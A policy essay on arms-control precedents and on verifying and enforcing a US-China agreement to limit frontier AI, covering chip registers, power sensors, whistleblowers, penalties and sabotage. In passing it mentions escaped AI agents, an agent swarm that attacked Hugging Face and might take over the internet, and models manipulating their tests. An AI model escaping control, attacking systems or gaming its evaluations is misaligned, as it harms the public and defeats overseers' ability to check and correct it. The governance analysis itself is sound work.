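The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of the programme's facilities in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that Russian diplomats were still repeating the tainted meat story several years later.

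The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington hesitates to act on such breaches because it wants to protect the negotiations, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet case fits this description, but leaving the convention would have gained Washington little, because President Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed.

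In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to the convention. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft, and over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part wanted to use it as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States then rejected the draft, even with changes.

The United States explained its objections in unusual detail in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Ambassador Donald Mahley said thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention, and their number and location kept changing. He said inspectors could visit only a small and almost random sample, but might still pick up trade secrets from drug companies or learn about American defences against biological attack. Even the most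 intrusive inspections physically possible, he said, would not produce accurate information.

Mahley's claim that no amount of inspection would be enough to catch cheating in biology goes further than Coe and Vaynman's argument. In their model, enough inspection always catches cheating, but it may reveal too much. Mahley contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories that inspectors can visit regularly.

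Training a frontier AI model is more like running a chemical plant, because it requires a large data centre. Adapting an open-weight model is more like biology, since anyone with suitable hardware can do it. Rules on training therefore look more enforceable than rules on what people do with a model after its release.

Pearson and colleagues think the United States was wrong to reject the protocol. The Clinton administration had also thought a protocol could deter cheating even if it could not prove compliance. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to treat any facility holding less than a set quantity of germs as compliant, which could have sheltered a weapons programme, and other countries had demands the West would never have accepted. Both views could be right, because the draft may have been worth having even if states could not have agreed on it.

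### Safety or containment?

Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American atomic monopoly. Chinese officials have a similar complaint about AI, because the United States wants to discuss safety while restricting China's supply of chips. Geopolitechs, whose writer used to practise international law, observed after the 2024 Geneva talks that states often suspect hidden motives in each other's international proposals.

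Washington has a similar suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Americans can easily read this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

Both suspicions have some basis. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage as one of three main purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several of them at once. The Baruch Plan would have preserved an American advantage during its early stages. China has used a security negotiation to attack export controls, which gives American officials a precedent for expecting it to turn AI safety talks towards controls on chips. In the talks on biological weapons, China, Iran, India and Pakistan proposed an independent panel that could overrule a country that refused to export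 sensitive biological equipment. They also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate such controls.

But a proposal can favour the country that makes it and still benefit the other. The useful test is whether the rule would restrict the proposer at the same time and to a similar degree. The demand in the Yuyuan Tantian post for audits of American companies is a version of this test, although it would have the Americans go first, much as Baruch asked the Soviets to.

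### Senators, companies and the party

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 opponents can block one even if every senator votes. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, told the other delegations that even if the protocol had been useful, he could not predict that the United States would ratify it.

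The need for approval at home can also hurt a proposal's chances before the other side sees it. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives accepted him. The earlier government report behind Baruch's plan deliberately did not mention penalties or the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch added provisions on both, which made the plan tougher in American eyes and harder for Moscow to accept.

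A president can avoid the Senate by making a political pledge or an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. The AI channel that opened in Geneva did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden. Ratified treaties are only somewhat safer. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned agreements with Moscow, on medium-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Either government could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would last long enough to be worth the concessions.

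AI companies have more influence here than weapons makers had in 1946, when governments owned and paid for nuclear technology. Asia Society reports that many in the industry are uneasy about classified government testing and that some see even voluntary review as the beginning of a licensing system. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) predicted that competition would make both governments reluctant to limit their own industries. But a company that expects regulation at home has a reason to support international rules that place the same burden on its foreign rivals, which may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI speak in favour of coordinated pacing.

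Xi Jinping can get an agreement ratified without having to persuade a body like the US Senate, and China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement within four months of its signing. He would find it much harder to deliver inspections. The army, the police and the Ministry of State Security all have a stake in AI, and China's negotiators cannot give them orders. The party also treats control of information about its own workings as a matter of survival. An inspector who asked which agencies use a company's models, and for what, would be asking about surveillance and censorship as well as safety.

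### Who would carry out the rules?

Asia Society's June 2026 analysis treats bureaucracy as a separate obstacle that would remain even if the two leaders trusted each other. Governing frontier AI requires technical testing, national security judgement, industry knowledge, diplomacy and access to the leader. No agency in either country combines all five, so Asia Society predicts that an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

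One difficulty is finding counterparts, because China has no equivalent of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another is secrecy, since the American order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough for special review. Classification keeps hackers from learning what the government looks for, but two countries cannot enforce a common limit if one keeps it secret from the other.

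More expertise exists than the diplomatic arrangements suggest. Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Asia Society thinks these weapons might be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither the United States nor China wants third parties to acquire them.

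A lack of capacity to carry out inspections looks like the weakest obstacle. In January 1988, a month after signing a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, the United States created an agency to carry out the treaty's inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors usually cost very little compared with an arms race. An AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring, since many of the qualified people work for the companies it would inspect, but that would be more a reason to delay enforceable rules than to refuse them.

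### Two agreements that states accepted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The launchers could move at night, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either.

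Negotiators solved this by narrowing the inspections. Inspectors would have access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspections would also end after a fixed period. Some cheating could still have gone unnoticed, but both sides thought the remaining risk was small enough to accept.

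Soviet thinking also changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, when the leadership concluded that the army objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Assessing the danger of inspection is partly a matter of judgement, and officials with something embarrassing to hide tend to exaggerate the danger. Some AI companies and Chinese ministries may do the same.

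The Montreal Protocol of the same year limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, even though it imposed costs on industry. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air from outside a country, so no country had to admit foreign inspectors. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, had opposed limits but came to support international ones as it developed substitutes. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, financial help. China joined in 1991.

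China's later conduct under the Montreal Protocol is encouraging. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. Public evidence from outside China was enough to prompt enforcement, at least when the violators were small factories and not the army.

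| Agreement | Could outsiders detect cheating without entering? | What states had to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Barely | The American monopoly; the Soviet bomb programme | No agreement |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No | Some business and defence secrets | The United States rejected it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Partly | One class of missile, while keeping others | Worked for decades; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
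| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Gases for which substitutes were coming | Almost complete phase-out |

In both successful cases, governments gave up something narrow and had a substitute for it. The INF Treaty left each side with plenty of other nuclear weapons, and people still had refrigerators. A general limit on frontier AI would leave governments without such a substitute. A rule against releasing the weights of models that can design pathogens is closer to those cases, because companies could still sell the models' other abilities.

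### What AI adds

Most of these obstacles would arise in any negotiation between armed rivals. Long before language models existed, states hid their weaknesses from inspectors, suspected each other's proposals and worried about ratification.

AI makes some obstacles to enforceable rules worse. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, additional nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. A government that is behind in AI therefore cannot assume that it has enough. Companies around the world were also making money from AI before governments tried to control it, whereas the economic value of nuclear power was still unclear in 1946. And AI capabilities spread within months, much faster than governments usually negotiate.

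The danger from AI is also harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons or ozone depletion. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan less than a year after Hiroshima, and scientists discovered the ozone hole two years before the Montreal Protocol. For loss of control, the nearest equivalent is the escaped agents of 2026, but governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan even after Hiroshima.

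## How an agreement could be checked and enforced

The AI rules that Washington and Beijing could accept most readily are often the hardest to check. Both governments would willingly ban the use of AI to design a plague, but a few people with a small number of chips could break that ban unnoticed. A limit on training frontier models is easier to police, but each government would have to give up far more to accept it.

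| What the rule limits | Example | What the other side has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to design biological weapons | What people ask models to do, even on private computers |
| Release | No company may offer a frontier model widely before it passes agreed tests | Which model the company is running and how it scores |
| Scale of training | No training run may use more than a set amount of computing | How many chips each country has and what they are doing |
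| Speed of development | Companies must wait between models until safety work catches up | The same, plus how far AI has taken over research inside the laboratories |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. Governments could partly avoid this problem by replacing a ban on using AI to make pathogens with a requirement that developers test whether each new frontier model helps people make them. Compliance with that requirement could be checked, but it would not address models whose weights are already public.

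A rule can also be easy to check but fail to address the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a company trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but this would not show that the model is safe.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

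The open letter from frontier lab employees did not call for an immediate slowdown. thezvi, who strongly endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the letter, so the company's support is weak evidence that it would accept a specific limit.

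Anthropic's chief executive was more specific in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

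His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

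On September 23, Dario Amodei presented a plan for governments to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system, Roytburg reports. This order is politically sensible, since a ban that nobody opposes gets the talks going. But it would give negotiators little practice in verification, because they would start with the rule that is hardest to verify.

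Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The objection has less force against binding legislation, which Amodei has since outlined. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

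Beijing has a different reason to object. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety.

Neither government welcomed the idea at the Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Kratsios saying that worries about control are "not a reason to pause" AI or to create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form technological cliques and called for open-source models.

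### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries should not try to negotiate a general speed limit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they agree on warning signs and on what each will slow or pause when the signs appear. Her candidates include:

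- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of chips
- working methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The two governments could agree that once AI runs half of a company's experiments without human direction, the company may not start a larger training run for three months. This would be easier to sign than a freeze because neither government would have to accept any limit today, and each might expect the other country's companies to reach the trigger first.

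Most of these signs are visible only inside a laboratory, and the company that would have to stop does the measuring. It could define an "experiment" so that the share never reaches half. Wagman accepts that evaluators inside American companies don't tell Beijing what it needs to know, and that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. Of her five signs, outsiders have the best chance of seeing chip use.

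The Center for American Progress suggested that the September talks start similarly, with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to slow down.

### A draft treaty with a ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter proposal in 2025. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence prematurely.

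The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations that chips perform) and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022, would have to keep it at a registered site.

An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take five years to reach the treaty's training limit, while 10,000 would take three days. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training anything like today's frontier models.

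The drafters acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful abilities and the American lead, and that verification could leak secrets. They offer a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. But the low threshold would be hard to enforce, because sixteen H100s fit in two servers and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips. Satellites could not find two servers, so the treaty would depend on knowing where nearly every advanced chip is.

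### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues assume that companies would first declare their chips and how they use them. Inspectors would then have four things to check:

1. The company really trained and ran its models in the way it declared.
2. Those models meet the agreed rules.
3. The chips in its known data centres are not doing any other large job.
4. Nobody is keeping a large stock of chips somewhere else.

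A violator has to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would build a hidden data centre and have only about a 20% chance of being caught. Money spent improving a strong check is therefore mostly wasted while a weak one remains.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, argues that strict control of even one stage of AI production can be useful. Chip manufacture is the obvious candidate, because few factories can make frontier AI chips. Inspectors could register every chip at the factory, then keep asking to see random samples until the owner destroys the chips.

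Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them to an undeclared site. If inspectors pick 460 entries at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 90% chance of choosing at least one that is missing.

But sampling can check only chips that are on the register. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to one estimate cited by Baker and colleagues, and inspectors would have to trace where such chips went. Chips that reached China in breach of American export controls would be especially difficult to register, because declaring them would mean admitting the breach. An agreement might need an amnesty for them, which would be unpopular in Washington. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

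Large data centres are easier to find. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would draw only 7 megawatts, as much as many factories use. If the owner spread those chips over 50 sites, each would look like an office building from outside. This would slow training because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a government might accept the delay to keep the cluster secret.

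Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement for this reason. They also prefer counting chips to counting electricity, because electricity has many other uses. Even a perfect map of data centres would not show whether a particular one was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Seeing what the chips compute

The most direct method is to have the chips record their own use. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved basic software, which could produce a signed record of each job. In principle this gives inspectors the clearest view, but the security features of current chips are probably too weak to withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Designers usually can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s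 would cost about $120 billion.

China would also be relying on chips designed by an American company. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, so China would hardly accept that chip's reports as evidence of American compliance, or trust the chip inside its own data centres.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides can examine a simple sensor more thoroughly than a complex chip. Baker and colleagues describe a check that combines sensors with repeated calculations:

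1. A company hands over encrypted records of a training run, including copies of the model at many stages.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. Chips that both sides have secured repeat those stretches, to see whether they lead to nearly the same result.
4. Sensors in the data centre measure how much power the chips used over the whole period.
5. If the declared work does not account for all of the power, the inspectors ask what else the chips were doing.

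A company might try to defeat step 5 by declaring a wasteful version of its real work, then using the spare capacity for secret training. To catch this, inspectors would need good models of how fast the work should run if done honestly. Researchers are working on this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on recordings of the current that Nvidia chips consume, including some made during training hidden inside declared customer service.

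Another approach is to tap the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to collect such evidence without a processor that both sides trust. The method covers only known clusters, leaving undeclared computers "fully outside" its scope.

All these checks could expose the secrets that make states refuse inspection. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre with two layers of guards. The inspecting country supplies and secures the machines inside, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the outer room, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals. A lot of data can enter, but little more than "pass" or "fail" can leave. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic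 using related technology, though Anthropic was a cooperative company in a friendly country.

Inspectors could prove that a company had run the agreed safety test on the right model, but the test might still fail to show that the model was dangerous. The UN (2025) warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers.

### Inspectors, informants and spies

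People could provide evidence sooner than new devices could. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians, buyers and managers, any of whom might report it. Suppose 200 people know about a violation, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it that year. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%.

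Potential whistleblowers would not really decide independently, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten them all at once. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk prison or worse. An American engineer could also face prosecution if the project were classified, but could turn to Congress and a freer press. Whistleblowing would therefore probably expose American violations more reliably than Chinese ones, which gives Washington a reason to want other methods as well.

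Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but that governments could abuse it. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. These evaluators could notice a second research team or a missing safety review, which a power meter would not detect. Anthropic has since started working with them. Extending the arrangement to China would mean placing Chinese evaluators at Anthropic and American ones at DeepSeek, or using neutral ones whom both governments trusted.

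Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's permission to monitor it, and they already do some of this work. But they may not be able to prove what they know. A government that reveals an intercepted message may lose the source, and a rival can dismiss the accusation as invented.

| Method | Is it available? | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Governments could start soon, with access to factories | Use old stocks, smuggled chips or an undeclared factory |
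| Satellite images and power records | Yes | Build small sites or put chips in an ordinary-looking building |
| Features inside chips | Partly, but probably not secure enough | Exploit a flaw in the hardware |
| Network taps | Needs research and new equipment | Disguise the traffic |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Needs research and trusted computing centres | Hide training inside inefficient declared work |
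| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, with little preparation | Use few people and choose them for loyalty |
| Intelligence | Yes | Keep secrets well |

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they think cheats could probably get round the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Turning those answers into equipment that can withstand attacks by Chinese and American intelligence agencies would take much more work. An agreement in 2027 would have to rely mostly on people, satellites and chip records.

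The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. This seems a good use of the dialogue, since preparing a method would not oblige either side to accept a limit. The two governments could begin with one retired data centre in each country, and each could invite the other's engineers to try to fool the sensors.

### Why any limit would wear out

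Chips improve, and programmers find ways to train the same model with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. A government could hide the smaller run much more easily, and a fixed limit on training computing that once prevented dangerous models would no longer prevent them.

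Negotiators could lower the ceiling each year, but inspectors would soon have to check ordinary businesses. Negotiators could also restrict chip production or research into more efficient training. Those rules would provide more time but would be far more intrusive, since an idea for a better algorithm is easy to hide.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently stop a given AI ability from spreading. Governments would instead use it to monitor the most advanced AI systems, so that they can understand a new danger and prepare defences before the ability becomes cheap. This approach suits cyberattacks quite well, since defenders can repair flaws in the time they gain, but is less suited to loss of control because nobody yet knows how long the necessary research would take.

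### How a delay helps the cheat

Even an inspection system that always catches violations may catch them too late. The basic condition for lasting restraint assumes that the other side notices a breach after one round. Suppose it takes k rounds instead. A cheat then receives T, the payoff for racing alone, in each of those rounds, and P, the payoff when both race, in every round after that. Restraint, worth R a round, is at least as good if

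[T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ) ≤ R/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

As before, δ is the discount factor, and the table uses invented payoffs of 3 if both countries show restraint and 1 if both race.

| Rounds before detection | Discount factor needed if racing alone pays 5 | If it pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

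With a payoff of 5, the ratio on the right-hand side is 0.5. A government that would be caught after four years must value next year's payoff at about 84% of this year's, compared with 50% if it would be caught after one year.

The condition also limits how long inspectors can take to detect a violation. A patient government that sees a 20% chance each year that somebody will build superintelligence and end the contest has a discount factor of 0.8. For that government, restraint holds with a detection delay of up to about three years if the payoff from racing alone is 5, but only about six months if the payoff is 20.

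In practice, detection is a matter of chance. If inspectors have a probability p of catching a continuing violation in each round, restraint holds when

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)].

With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11% chance of detection each year is enough to deter cheating for the smaller prize, but the larger prize requires a 94% chance. Fairly loose inspection could therefore protect an agreement such as one on testing models before release, where cheating gains a few months of sales. A ban on superintelligence would need near-perfect and very fast inspection if the winner really would take everything.

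The delay includes the time governments spend arguing about what they have found. American officials did not firmly accuse China of breaking the 2015 hacking accord until late 2018, and that dispute was over fairly ordinary crimes. An AI agreement would need a short deadline for explaining suspicious evidence. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties.

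### Penalties short of force

No institution could easily punish either country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Unless they gave up the veto for this purpose, as Baruch wanted, each would have to punish the other's breaches itself.

The simplest penalty for a violation is for the other side to stop complying too. This needs no new law, and the restraint condition is built on it. But it works badly against small breaches, because a government that ends the whole agreement over one late declaration also loses the benefits. It works even worse against very large breaches, because if the violator has already built a system that gives it a decisive lead, the other side gains little by racing again. An agreement could allow limited responses, such as a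 matching increase in training for every undeclared run, though each increase would add to the shared danger.

If China broke an agreement, the United States could cut off its supply of chips. This would hurt Chinese companies directly, and the United States already has export controls it could use. But it has already used much of this power. China cannot buy the best chips now, so it has little to lose from a threat to withhold them. The threat would carry more weight if the United States first allowed more sales. Each cut-off also encourages China to make its own chips. China could not punish American cheating in the same way, though its control of rare earths, metals that many electronics factories need, gives it some leverage.

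Engineers might design chips to enforce an agreement by shutting down unless they regularly received a digital licence confirming that the owner had complied. Hidden data centres would then soon become useless. Whoever issued the licences could also use an unrelated dispute as a reason to shut down chips that a rival's economy depended on, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. China would want a veto over the shutdown of Chinese chips, which would let it block the penalty when Washington needed to impose it.

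Sanctions on banks, companies or officials are more flexible, and the threat of them helped bring Meng Jianzhu to Washington in 2015. But they tend to hurt the country that imposes them too. Its exporters and allies will press for exceptions, and a government that wants a trade deal may overlook a violation. Sanctions also get mixed up with other disputes, as the tariffs of 2018 did.

All these penalties require someone to decide who was responsible. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a foreign customer might do so on rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory. A government that reported promptly would show that it was probably not involved, while failing to report would count as evidence against it.

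### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rely on a harsher deterrent. If one country seemed about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The three men call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

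Unlike a treaty, this deterrent doesn't require governments to sign anything. It also avoids the objection that ordinary retaliation comes too late, because the sabotage happens before the cheating country has won. Data centres are large, fragile and dependent on outside power and cooling. A government that expected an attack on them might see little point in racing.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because rivals would find it harder to tell when to attack. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other until it succeeds. The decisive advance could also be a new method that needs few chips. Rivals would have to attack on a guess, because if they waited for proof they might be too late.

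Sabotage might also achieve little. Engineers keep copies of a model in several places and can restart a corrupted run, so a cyberattack might delay them by only a few weeks. Bombing would do more damage, but it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Many leaders would not risk that to stop a model whose danger was uncertain, and a rival who knew this would take the threat less seriously. If leaders were prepared to bomb, a mistaken intelligence report could start a war.

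The threat also encourages concealment, since a government that expects attacks will put its data centres underground, spread them out and keep quiet about its progress. It may also refuse to register them, because a register would show an attacker where to strike. Baker and colleagues consider this last fear manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two countries could still have struck back after an attack, whereas a country that lost its only frontier data centre might have no equivalent way to recover its position.

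Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, although fear of it could make governments more willing to accept inspection. A government with nothing to hide would have a reason to let foreigners check a suspicious building if they might otherwise attack it.
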